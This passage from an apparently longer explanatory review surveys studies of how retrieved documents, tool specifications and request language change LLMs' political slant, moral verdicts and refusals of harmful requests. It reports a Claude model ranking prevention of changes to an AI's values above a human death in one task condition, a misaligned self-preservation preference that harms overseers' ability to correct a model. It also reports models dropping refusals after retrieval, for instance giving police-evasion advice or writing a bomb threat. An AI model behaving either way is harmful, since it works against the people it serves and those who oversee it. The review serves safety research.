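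However, the selective bias figures don't fit this explanation. After DPO, Llama repeated a slightly larger share of every side's slanted facts, while its bias ratio fell by two thirds. By the definitions above, its answers would have to contain about three times as many facts, rather than be shorter. The two measures average over different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large mismatch. The methods clearly reduced the neutral information in answers, but it is uncertain whether they removed any slant.

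### How the retriever adds or removes slant

PoliFrameQA gives each model one article from every side. In a working system, the retriever selects the passages, and its selection can favor one side. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how much this bias affects the answer. They asked six models 200 political questions, each with a choice between a liberal and a conservative answer. For a question about the effects of the minimum wage, the options were that raising it helps low-income workers or that it destroys jobs. The retriever supplied one passage per question from a collection of political texts.

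The researchers used the same scale for passages and answers:

lean = share that is conservative − share that is liberal

A lean of −1 means that everything is liberal, +1 that everything is conservative, and 0 that the two are balanced. The retriever's ordinary lean was −0.43. The researchers then retrained the retriever's embedding model many times to produce versions with different leans, and connected 20 of them to each language model. The relation was close to a straight line:

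answer lean = s × retriever lean + model's own lean + remainder

The number s is the model's sensitivity to its passages. If s is 1, the answers change as much as the retriever's lean does, and if s is 0, they don't change with it at all. This table gives the results for five of the models. The last column is a rough estimate of s, calculated from the two columns before it, assuming the ordinary retriever lies on the line.

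| Model | Answer lean, no passage | Answer lean, ordinary retriever | Retriever lean that balances the answers | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

The ordinary retriever leaned liberal, but it made the Llama and Mistral answers less liberal because these models leaned even further that way without it. So whether retrieval adds or removes slant depends on the model as well as the passages, and balanced passages don't guarantee balanced answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced answers only when the retriever's lean was 0.40, or about seven conservative passages for every three liberal ones.

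The largest Llama model was the most sensitive. With balanced passages, its answers would have a lean of about −0.04, compared with −0.81 without passages. The formula gives this result only if the remainder is about 0.77, almost enough to cancel the model's own lean. Kim and colleagues attribute the remainder to factors such as the quality and relevance of the passages, but their prompts suggest another cause. They asked the model for the best answer when it had no passage, but for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it had one. A model that follows this instruction will choose the option that the passage supports, whatever it would have chosen otherwise.

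The team also changed the collection while keeping the retriever the same, which is closer to what happens when an office replaces its documents. They took 2,564 political texts, half liberal and half conservative, and varied the proportions. With the ordinary retriever, the lean of Llama 3.1 405B's answers again changed roughly linearly with the lean of the collection. Updating an agent's corpus could therefore change its political answers, even if the model and search software stay the same.

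Most systems retrieve more than one passage, and their order can matter. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave four small open models up to five passages and set the probability that each position held a liberal or a conservative one. They found that a weighted sum predicted the answers well:

answer lean = w₁ × lean of passage 1 + w₂ × lean of passage 2 + … + constant

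Suppose, with invented numbers, that w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 0.2 and the constant is −0.1. With a conservative passage first and a liberal one second, the lean is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. Swapping the passages changes it to −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.4. A reranker could therefore reverse the typical answer without adding or removing any documents. In the experiment, Llama and Gemma gave more weight to the first passages on political questions, while Qwen weighted them more evenly. The weights predicted the lean for held-out combinations with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. The fit was less reliable for questions about gender, especially in Gemma with five passages.

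The collection in this experiment was politically balanced, and retrieval from it made Llama's answers much less one-sided. Their lean went from −0.72 without passages to −0.30 with one and −0.25 with five. Gemma also became more balanced on the questions it answered, going from about −0.9 without passages to about −0.2 with one, although the first figure comes from only about 22 answers. Its lean across all questions moved the other way, from −0.10 to −0.165, because the researchers counted refusals as zero and Gemma refused 89% of the questions without passages but 15.5% with one.

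### From reported facts to verdicts

Choosing between two political claims is different from judging whether a son has wronged his sister. Two studies come closer to testing moral judgments like this by varying the text around a choice, but neither uses retrieved documents.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* covers 22 models and 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added a short detail to each dilemma, such as the hostages' "terrified screams", or made the hostages members of the person's family. These additions made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break the rule. Initially strict models moved about as far as lenient ones, so a model's strictness in a plain test is a poor predictor of how it will react to a fuller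 account.

People's judgments also shift with the details of a dilemma. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, support for breaking the rule rose by 12 points when a relative was at stake, 10 points with an emotional description and 8 points when the text spelled out the consequences. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models. Even models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas were often swayed by different details.

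How well this carries over to retrieval depends on the document. The added details were facts of the case, and the model had no reason to doubt them. A retrieved ruling describes a different family, so the model could decide it doesn't apply. But if an agent searches the sister's own file and finds a letter about her years nursing their mother, the letter works much like the added details.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task while keeping the choices the same. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in total. Some were between countries, such as which of two has the more interesting culture, and others were between outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving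 a sum of money.

The task affected the choices much more than small changes in wording did. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of comparisons between tasks showed a statistically significant difference in country preferences, compared with 10% when the prompt was only paraphrased and 5% when the randomness of the model's output was changed.

The models' broad priorities among the outcomes hardly changed. Their rankings of all 50 outcomes under different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. The finer trade-offs were less stable. The researchers used the models' choices to calculate exchange rates, which express how much of one outcome a model treats as equal in value to another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two extremes and even random variation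 would push it above 1. Between two conditions, the rates differed by an average factor of 1.55.

Some of the changes would still matter in practice. In the school essay task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script task and for none in the other three conditions.

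The prompts in all five conditions named a task but contained no facts or arguments about the options, so none resembled retrieved documents. A corpus of forum posts might have a similar effect if it led the model to write like a forum user, but that would need a separate test. Comparing corpora requires giving both agents exactly the same task. If one office asked for a letter to the family and the other for a case note, the agents' verdicts might differ for that reason alone.

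### How large could the effect of content be?

Suppose one office's retriever returns an even mix of liberal and conservative passages (a lean of 0), and the other's returns three conservative passages for every liberal one (a lean of 0.5). With Llama 3.1 8B, whose estimated s is 0.6, the two offices' answers would differ in lean by about 0.3. A change of 1 in lean means that half of the answers switch sides, so about 15% would switch. The figure is about 25% for Llama 3.1 405B and only 2 or 3% for Gemma 2 27B.

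For comparison, changing the language in which models reason shifted their moral verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average. Content alone could therefore produce a difference between two corpora at least as large as the language effects researchers have found. Someone who sees a gap of 10 or 15 points between an English and an Arabic corpus can't infer that language contributed to it.

These figures are probably too high for a moral case, though, because the models had to pick one of two options and were prompted to rely on the passage.

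### Reporting a view and adopting it

The instruction to answer from the passage also makes it hard to tell whether these experiments measured the model's view or the passage's. If a passage argues that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs and the model picks the option that says so, it may only be reporting what it read. A model reports a view when it attributes it to someone else, as in "under these rulings, a daughter receives a fixed share", and adopts the view when it applies it as its own standard and concludes that the son has wronged his sister.

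Many answers fall between the two. The models in PoliFrameQA didn't endorse a position, but they repeated one side's selection of facts without attributing it. A reader who takes such an answer as a neutral summary can absorb the source's slant.

To tell whether a model is reporting the documents' view or adopting it, researchers could ask it both what the documents imply about the son's conduct and whether, all things considered, he has wronged his sister. Answers to the first question should change with the corpus. If answers to the second change just as much while the applicable law and the facts of the case stay the same, the model has adopted the documents' view, at least for that answer. Stronger evidence would be a change in its verdict on a related matter that the documents don't mention, such as whether a brother who was given the family business owes his sister anything. None of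 the experiments in this section made these comparisons.

An agent can't always just report that lawyers and judges disagree. If the caseworker asks it to draft a settlement, it has to propose who gets the house. It can explain the disagreement in the draft, but its proposal will follow one rule or the other.

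## How retrieved documents change what an agent refuses to do

An agent also makes a judgment when it refuses to help. Suppose the brother gets access to the mediation service's system and asks how to hide the house from his sister's claim. The system should refuse in both offices, but several studies have found that models refuse less often once they can retrieve documents. The cause could be the documents' content, topic or length, or the instructions and tools that come with retrieval. The two offices have different documents but the same instructions and tools. If the instructions or tools are the cause, refusals will drop equally in both offices, and replacing the corpus won't change that.

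### Unsafe answers from safe passages

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five passages from English Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without passages and to 9.2% with them. Unsafe answers also rose sharply in most of the other models. The researchers instructed the models to use only the passages, but also allowing them to use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

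Harmful passages explain only a small part of this increase. The researchers had two other models check the passages, and counted a set of five passages as unsafe if both models flagged the same one. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
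| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is the average of the last two columns, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

An unsafe set of retrieved documents made an unsafe answer four times as likely as a safe set did, but unsafe sets were so rare that about 82% of unsafe answers followed safe sets.

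An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. One model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading the police. A guide to how courts trace hidden property could similarly help the brother hide the house. The models also added facts from their own knowledge, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The researchers suspect that a model treats the request as a source-summarizing task, which its safety training didn't cover. If so, the instructions are partly responsible, since they changed along with the passages.

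Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed when given safe passages. Gemma-7B was bad at using documents, which made it seem safer. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered correctly 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time, far more often than any other model.

Some of the answers that replaced refusals might also be welcome in another setting. The study counts unlicensed legal advice as a harm, but An and colleagues note that answering a legal question may be acceptable if the corpus consists of statutes. A mediation service, for example, would want its system to explain inheritance law.

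### Fewer refusals in agents

Yu and colleagues measured the drop in refusals when agents run their own searches. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models both without tools and with access to Wikipedia or the web. On a set of harmful web tasks, the models refused 84% of requests on average without tools. The Wikipedia agents refused 63%, and two kinds of web agent refused about 60%.

The researchers then added safety prompts, which told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterward. Average refusals rose to between 70% and 75%, recovering roughly half of the loss. Larger models did better but still refused less often as agents. Gemma 3 27B, for example, refused 91% of these tasks without tools and 70% as a Wikipedia agent.

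Refusals also fell on questions about stereotypes, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. This result is harder to interpret because that question has a factual answer, and an agent that looks up the statistics may give a better reply than a model that declines to answer.

To find the cause of the loss in safety, Yu and colleagues varied the amount of retrieved text for one small Llama model. Most of the loss appeared with a single document, and allowing up to ten documents in each of four rounds of searching added little. Better searches, which found the relevant documents about three times as often on a separate test, didn't make the agent less safe. Based on these results, they claim that the mere presence of retrieved text is responsible.

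However, the agent that read one document also had a search tool and instructions to use it, which the plain model didn't have. To show that the document caused the difference, the researchers would have needed to test an agent with the same tool and instructions but no document. They suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may override a model's safety training.

Both studies used old models, the newest from early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The cause of the loss is still an open question.

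### Replacing the documents with random ones

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to separate the effects of the documents' content, topic and length. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, articles on the same topic that didn't contain it, and random harmless articles. The next table shows how often the replies gave the specific harmful information requested.

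| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, but a reply can be harmful without matching the expected answer, so the researchers also had three automated judges rate each reply's harmfulness. The judges often disagreed, but by majority vote all five models gave harmful replies most often when the answer was present. With articles on the same topic, three models gave harmful replies about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often than without documents, and Qwen gave them much more often.

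The models behaved safely with random articles, which suggests that neither length nor the mere presence of text caused the harmful behavior. The most harmful condition also generally had the fewest documents, since the models received only one article when the answer was present and usually three in the other conditions. An and colleagues had found that more passages made models less safe, but their passages were all chosen for relevance, so each additional one may have raised the chance that the model found something it could use.

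The comparison with the no-document condition has the same flaw as in the earlier study. Models with documents were told to use only those documents, while models without any were told to use their own knowledge. A model that follows the first instruction has little to answer with when its documents are about gardening. But the three conditions with documents used the same instruction, so the large differences among them must come from the documents.

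It is less clear whether a passage can weaken refusals just by being on the same topic as the request. An and colleagues suggested that a relevant but harmless passage leads a model to reveal what it already knows. RAG-Safety-Bench clearly supports this only for Qwen. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen answered that its documents lacked the details and then offered general steps of its own. The two studies may disagree partly because An and colleagues labeled a passage unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, so an ordinary encyclopedia article with a few usable facts could pass as safe. RAG-Safety-Bench got all its harmful answers using ordinary Wikipedia articles.

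The benchmark also distinguishes refusing because a request is wrong from declining because the documents don't contain the answer. When Phi had no documents, it told a user who asked about causing fatal car accidents that it would not discuss harmful activities. With random documents, it replied that it had no information on the subject. The second kind of refusal could disappear once someone adds the missing document. If only one office's system tells the brother how to hide the house, the reason may be that only its corpus covers hidden property, and the two systems could still have the same values.

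### Pasting a page or fetching it

The team that tested translated web pages had earlier compared the effect of a page's content with the effect of how the model receives it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 English web pages related to 320 harmful requests. They rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it). They gave the requests to eight open models in several ways, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

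The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with a page pasted into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool. Reading the page accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86 increase, and fetching it accounts for the other 0.19. When the fetched page was off topic, the average was 1.72, which supports RAG-Safety-Bench's finding that irrelevant text doesn't make models less safe.

Timing made a difference as well. If the model fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request only afterward, the average fell from 2.66 to 2.44. The researchers call this commitment bias: a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. They combine the effects in a sum, which with their averages becomes roughly:

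increase in score = 0.23 (topic) + 0.22 (fetching for the harmful request) + 0.66 × stance

Stance runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for a page that directly helps with it. The 0.23 is the increase for opposing pages minus the 0.22. This subtraction assumes that the effects add up. The formula applies only to pages on the topic of the request. Pages with different stances also differ in length and source, so the 0.66 may not be due to stance alone.

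By this formula, even a page that warns against the act raises the score by 0.45. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one when given a page of evacuation procedures. Adding warnings to a corpus might therefore not make an agent more cautious.

This seems to contradict RAG-Safety-Bench, where most models were no less safe with relevant documents that lacked the answer. The choice of models explains some of the difference. Four of the eight models in the web-page study were versions of Qwen2.5, the family that was the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench. Opposing pages raised the Qwen models' scores by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four models. Among those four, the increase was 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The effect of topic seems to vary widely between models, so a company would have to measure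 it in the model it uses.

### Tool specifications

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that a model can refuse far fewer harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot, even without retrieved documents. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

The agent's input differed by including a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a structured format. To find out which of these was responsible, the researchers examined the model's internal activity, which differs between harmful and harmless requests. They used this difference to calculate a refusal score for each request, then measured the probability that a harmful request would score higher than a harmless one. This probability is 1 if the scores separate the two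 kinds of request perfectly and 0.5 if the scores don't distinguish them at all.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chatbot with long harmless text | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and instructions only | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent input, specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
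| Full agent input, specifications in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Adding the specifications caused the largest drop in every model. Rewriting them as plain text removed most of the drop, but replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the structured format did not. The format is therefore a more likely cause than the meaning, perhaps because models learned in training to respond to it by acting. Adding a long harmless text to the chatbot's input made little difference, which is further evidence that length is not the cause.

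Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. The model first reads plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether the request is safe. It receives the structured specifications only if it approves the request. Across four models, including GPT5.4-mini and Gemini3.1-Flash, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the same check used structured specifications, refusals reached 45.0%, so slightly less than half of the improvement came from simply adding a check.

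Plain text mainly helped the two small open models. With the plain-text check, GPT5.4-mini refused fewer harmful requests than with the structured one (57.4% against 66.4%), although it handled harmless requests much better. The format clearly matters in small models but may have less effect on refusals in stronger ones.

This account competes with any explanation based on the corpus because it predicts that the agent will refuse less even before it has read any documents. Yu and colleagues compared models without tools to agents with tools, so tool specifications could explain much of the drop in refusals that they attributed to retrieved text. If so, the two offices would see the same drop whatever documents they used.

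Tool specifications can't explain everything, however. An and colleagues and RAG-Safety-Bench placed documents directly in the prompt, without tools, and still found large effects. Nawal and colleagues found that answers were about as harmful after fetching an off-topic page as they were without tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, who measured whether a model refused a task or carried it out. A model could agree too readily to fetch a page and then find nothing in it to use in a harmful answer. Tools probably weaken refusals when the agent decides whether to act, and documents when it writes its answer.

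### Refusals in different languages

The language of a request also affects how often models refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text exists in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group, which includes Arabic, and 43.9% in the group with the least. They rarely refused harmless requests in any group.

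A model might fail to recognize a harmful request in a language it has seldom seen, or recognize it and still not refuse. To find out which, the researchers built a harmfulness score from the models' internal activity in languages with plenty of text, then applied it to languages with little. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most languages, but harmful requests scored lower overall in those with little text, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of these languages. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, which suggests that the models had recognized much of the harm.

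In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that models have no representation of harm that works in every language. They measured how much of the English refusal signal appeared in small models when the requests were in four African languages. In most combinations of model and language, it was less than 10%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made no consistent difference.

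These findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. As an invented example, suppose that harmful requests in English score 10, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In another language, harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones score 1. The score still separates the two kinds perfectly, as Aziz and colleagues found in many cases, but the gap is only 10% of the English gap, and the model never refuses. The studies still disagree, because Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests in some combinations scored lower than harmless ones. The studies used different parts of the models, and one derived its score from English alone while the other used ten languages.

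A low rate of harmful answers in a language doesn't prove that a model is refusing. In their later study of languages, Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarize the goal of each harmful request. Four small open models identified 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10% to 48% in each of four languages with less web text. When these models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers that the researchers checked were real refusals. About half cited the language as the problem or were unusable. A stronger model might understand the same requests and comply, although most of the harmless answers from the larger and commercial models were real refusals.

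In the same study, a general tendency to use the tool more didn't fully explain the higher fetch rate for harmful requests in other languages. Four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests both in English and in one of the languages with little web text, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in the other language. The increase also appeared when the request didn't include a web address and the models had to choose a page themselves.

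Translating only the system's instructions and tool descriptions out of English raised the commercial models' fetch rate for harmful requests by 6 to 12 points, depending on the language. If the mediation service translated its instructions and tool descriptions for its Arabic-speaking staff, the two offices would differ in more than their documents.

Separate safety filters can also miss harmful requests in other languages. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) examined a system that answers questions in five languages from English documents containing invented personal data. Some leaks may have occurred because translation made the user's intention less explicit. The filter checked only the question and let it through, but the model also had the documents and could answer it.

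### When only the documents change language

If the brother asks in English in both offices, only the documents differ. Nawal and colleagues found that translating only the web page didn't consistently make answers more harmful, perhaps because the models rarely changed the language of their answers. The small open models still answered in English 83% of the time, and the others did so at least 94% of the time. When the researchers instead translated the request into Chinese or Hindi, the commercial models answered in English only about 6% of the time.

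When the commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the rate of harmful answers rose by 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi and by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points for two languages with less web text. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. If the same holds for Arabic, Arabic documents could weaken refusals by leading the system to answer in Arabic.

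The experiment also let the page's language affect only the final answer, because the models decided whether to fetch the page before reading it. An agent that searches repeatedly has already read the documents from one search when it decides whether to search again. The language of those documents could affect that decision, but no study found so far has tested this.

The translated pages all contained help with the harmful request, and the studies that compared helpful pages, warnings, and relevant pages without the answer used only English. It is therefore unknown whether an Arabic warning affects refusals differently from an English one, or how the language and content of documents together affect refusals over several searches.

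## How the choice of corpus can set an agent's values, by design or unnoticed

The mediation service can change how its system answers just by replacing documents, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. If someone removed the Arabic rulings, a caseworker would see the same program and model name but might get different advice. Some developers deliberately choose documents to match the values of a particular group. In other systems nobody has made that choice, and the values in the answers depend partly on what the search happens to find.

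### Who controls the documents

Several parties influence what an agent reads, and most of them never deal with its users. The table shows what each could change if the mediation service's system also searched the web.

| Party | What it can change | What a caseworker would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | When the model searches, in which language, and how closely it follows documents | At most a new version number |
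| Search provider | Which pages are in the index and how they rank | Different sources, if the system lists them |
| Mediation service | The collection, its translations and the instructions | Nothing, unless the service announces it |
| Editors of a source | The facts and wording on a page | The same link as before |
| Outside publishers | What there is to find on a subject | Perhaps an unfamiliar source |

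When a chatbot favors sources in one language, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots cited English-language sources even for questions about regions where most news is in other languages. The paper gives four possible reasons: English sources may dominate coverage of those events, the models may have learned a preference for English in training, the search provider may rank English pages higher, or the models may phrase their searches in a way that favors English. Publishers, the model's developer or the search provider could therefore be responsible, and the citations alone can't show which.

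Outside publishers can also get their material into collections that other people trust. The Pravda network is a group of Russian-aligned websites aimed at audiences in more than 80 countries. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About half the links were in Russian and 30% in Ukrainian. Some of the Wikipedia pages may link to the network to criticize it. A system that searches only Wikipedia would read the article but not the linked page, so the network would affect its answers only if an editor had repeated the network's claims. An agent that follows links could read the linked page itself.

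### A corpus made of people's values

The most direct way to set values through a corpus is to fill it with descriptions of what people value. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) does this with the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and other subjects. It uses answers that 97,221 people gave from 2017 to 2022.

To build the corpus, a language model summarized each person's answers on 13 topics and merged the summaries into one paragraph about that person's values. It wrote a separate paragraph about the person's age, country, education, religion and other demographic details. The researchers then tried to predict the answers of people in six other surveys.

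One of these people was a 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education and no religion. The retriever compared his demographic paragraph with those in the corpus to find the 100 most similar people, and a reranker reduced these to three. One of the three was a 28-year-old Chinese office worker whose summary mentioned personal autonomy and skepticism toward institutions. The model read the three profiles and the first man's demographics, then chose the answer he would probably give when asked whether the number of children people have is a personal matter in which the government should not interfere.

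The researchers reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and counted how often the model matched the person's real answer. These are the averages over the six surveys:

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Five example answers | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| The person's demographics | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Demographics and examples | 57.2% | 56.6% |
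| Demographics and three retrieved profiles (ValuesRAG) | 62.0% | 59.8% |

ValuesRAG had the best average accuracy with both models. For GPT-4o mini, adding demographics to the bare question raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and the retrieved profiles added another 4.3, so almost two thirds of the gain came from the demographics. Accuracy also varied widely between surveys. GPT-4o mini with ValuesRAG correctly predicted 77.8% of answers in the American survey but only 50.3% in the Latin American one, about the same as a coin toss. Always choosing the more common answer to each question would score at least 50% in any survey.

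Better information about a person's values didn't help much either. In another test, GPT-4o mini received a summary of some of a person's answers, without any demographics, and correctly predicted 68.9% of the rest, compared with 67.5% from demographics alone. Either the summaries leave out much of what matters, or people's answers to some questions don't predict their answers to others well.

The prompt told the model to respond as the person in question, so these scores measure how well it predicts someone's values, not whether it adopts them. To set an agent's values this way, a developer would also have to instruct it to apply the retrieved values when it gives advice. Seo and colleagues suggest a use of this kind, writing that non-governmental organizations could be more persuasive if they built models that reflect particular values while staying close to those of their users. Users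 might well want to know that an adviser had been set up this way.

### Letting the system choose the corpus

ValuesRAG always searches the same collection. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, built a system that chooses a collection to fit the culture a question is about. One model, the planner, selects from Wikipedias in 13 languages. It mostly picks the language of the question, but adds others if the question mentions, for example, a local institution. A second model, the critic, scores each retrieved document from 0 to 5 on four criteria and combines the scores:

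total = relevance + ½ × (usefulness + specificity + compatibility)

Compatibility is how well the document fits the question's context, including its cultural setting. To be kept, a document must score at least 6 in total and at least 2 on every criterion. If the remaining documents aren't enough to answer the question, the planner chooses new collections, rewrites the search and tries again.

Because each criterion has a minimum score, the critic can reject a document on one criterion alone. Suppose a document scores 5 for relevance, 4 for usefulness, 4 for specificity and 1 for compatibility. The system discards it even though its total of 9.5 is well above the threshold. On a factual question about Korean holidays, this rule might remove an article about holidays in Japan. On a moral question, it could remove an outsider's criticism of a local custom, which the user may need to read.

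Lee and colleagues tested CORAL on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries, asked in English. A small Llama model answered 62.1% correctly without documents, 63.5% when it searched all 13 Wikipedias together, and 67.8% with CORAL. For countries whose languages have little web text, CORAL scored 61.8%, four points more than the best simpler method. Some of the improvement may come from the critic, a far larger model than the one writing the answers, rather than from the choice of culture.

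A second test used questions in Korean about Korean culture. The small model did better when the system translated the question and searched English Wikipedia (56.1%) than when it searched Korean Wikipedia (53.5%). CORAL, which could use both, scored 58.9%. The small model may read English better than Korean, but a developer still can't assume that documents in the local language will produce the best answers about local life.

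All these questions have correct answers, so the experiment tests knowledge of cultures, not the values a system applies. With moral questions, the planner would need to decide whose values are relevant. If the sister has an Arabic name and lives in Manchester, the planner might search Arabic rulings because of her name, although English law applies and she may not want to follow any other.

### When context steers a model and when training holds

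Developers can try to adjust a model's values to a culture without retrieval, and the results suggest when a corpus might succeed. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from two international surveys to ten models in 11 languages. Some prompts also told the model to answer from the perspective of a particular country. This instruction brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than asking in its language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

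Neither method changed the models' answers much. The answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt and wherever the developer was based.

Claude's answers shifted even less in a test that mentioned a country without asking for its perspective. The test asked for advice on 55 issues on which countries differ strongly, and some requests began with a line saying where the user was writing from. Across 12 countries, the positions implied by the advice shifted by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. They didn't change at all in three quarters of the comparisons, and when they did, they moved toward the country's typical views 60% of the time. Another copy of Claude scored the advice, and its scoring could have hidden some differences or introduced others.

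Claude's answers are not generally hard to shift. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries while performing different writing tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most changeable. Its preferences differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, against 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The questions included which country has "better vibes", and Claude's developer probably never trained it to hold a position on that. The advice requests included questions about gender equality and tolerance, which safety training is more likely to cover.

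The prompts also set different tasks. When a model is told to answer as a Japanese respondent, the correct answer is the one that reflects Japanese values. A user who mentions living in Japan may want advice that fits Japanese customs, or may be asking a chatbot because the local advice was unwelcome. Context therefore seems to influence a model most when the prompt specifies whose view to give or when training has left the question open. Training resists that influence better when the model gives its own advice on a subject its developer cared about.

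A corpus could have more influence than the name of a country, because documents contain reasons as well as a location. But it might not overcome training on every point. Suppose the Arabic rulings give a daughter half a son's share. Claude could report the rule accurately and still recommend that the brother and sister divide the house equally. A model with weaker training on gender equality might recommend the half share, in which case the corpus would have set that model's values but not Claude's.

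Developers have started to test how context affects their models' preferences. Trhlik and colleagues mention an Anthropic system card, a company's report on a new model, in which preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how. As they describe it, the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about model welfare. The mediation service could not learn from it what happens after connecting a collection of rulings.

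### State media in chatbot answers

Audits of public chatbots show that a search can favor certain publishers even if nobody chose them for their values. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers seven AI systems and news outlets in 77 countries. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Chinese produced 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state media.

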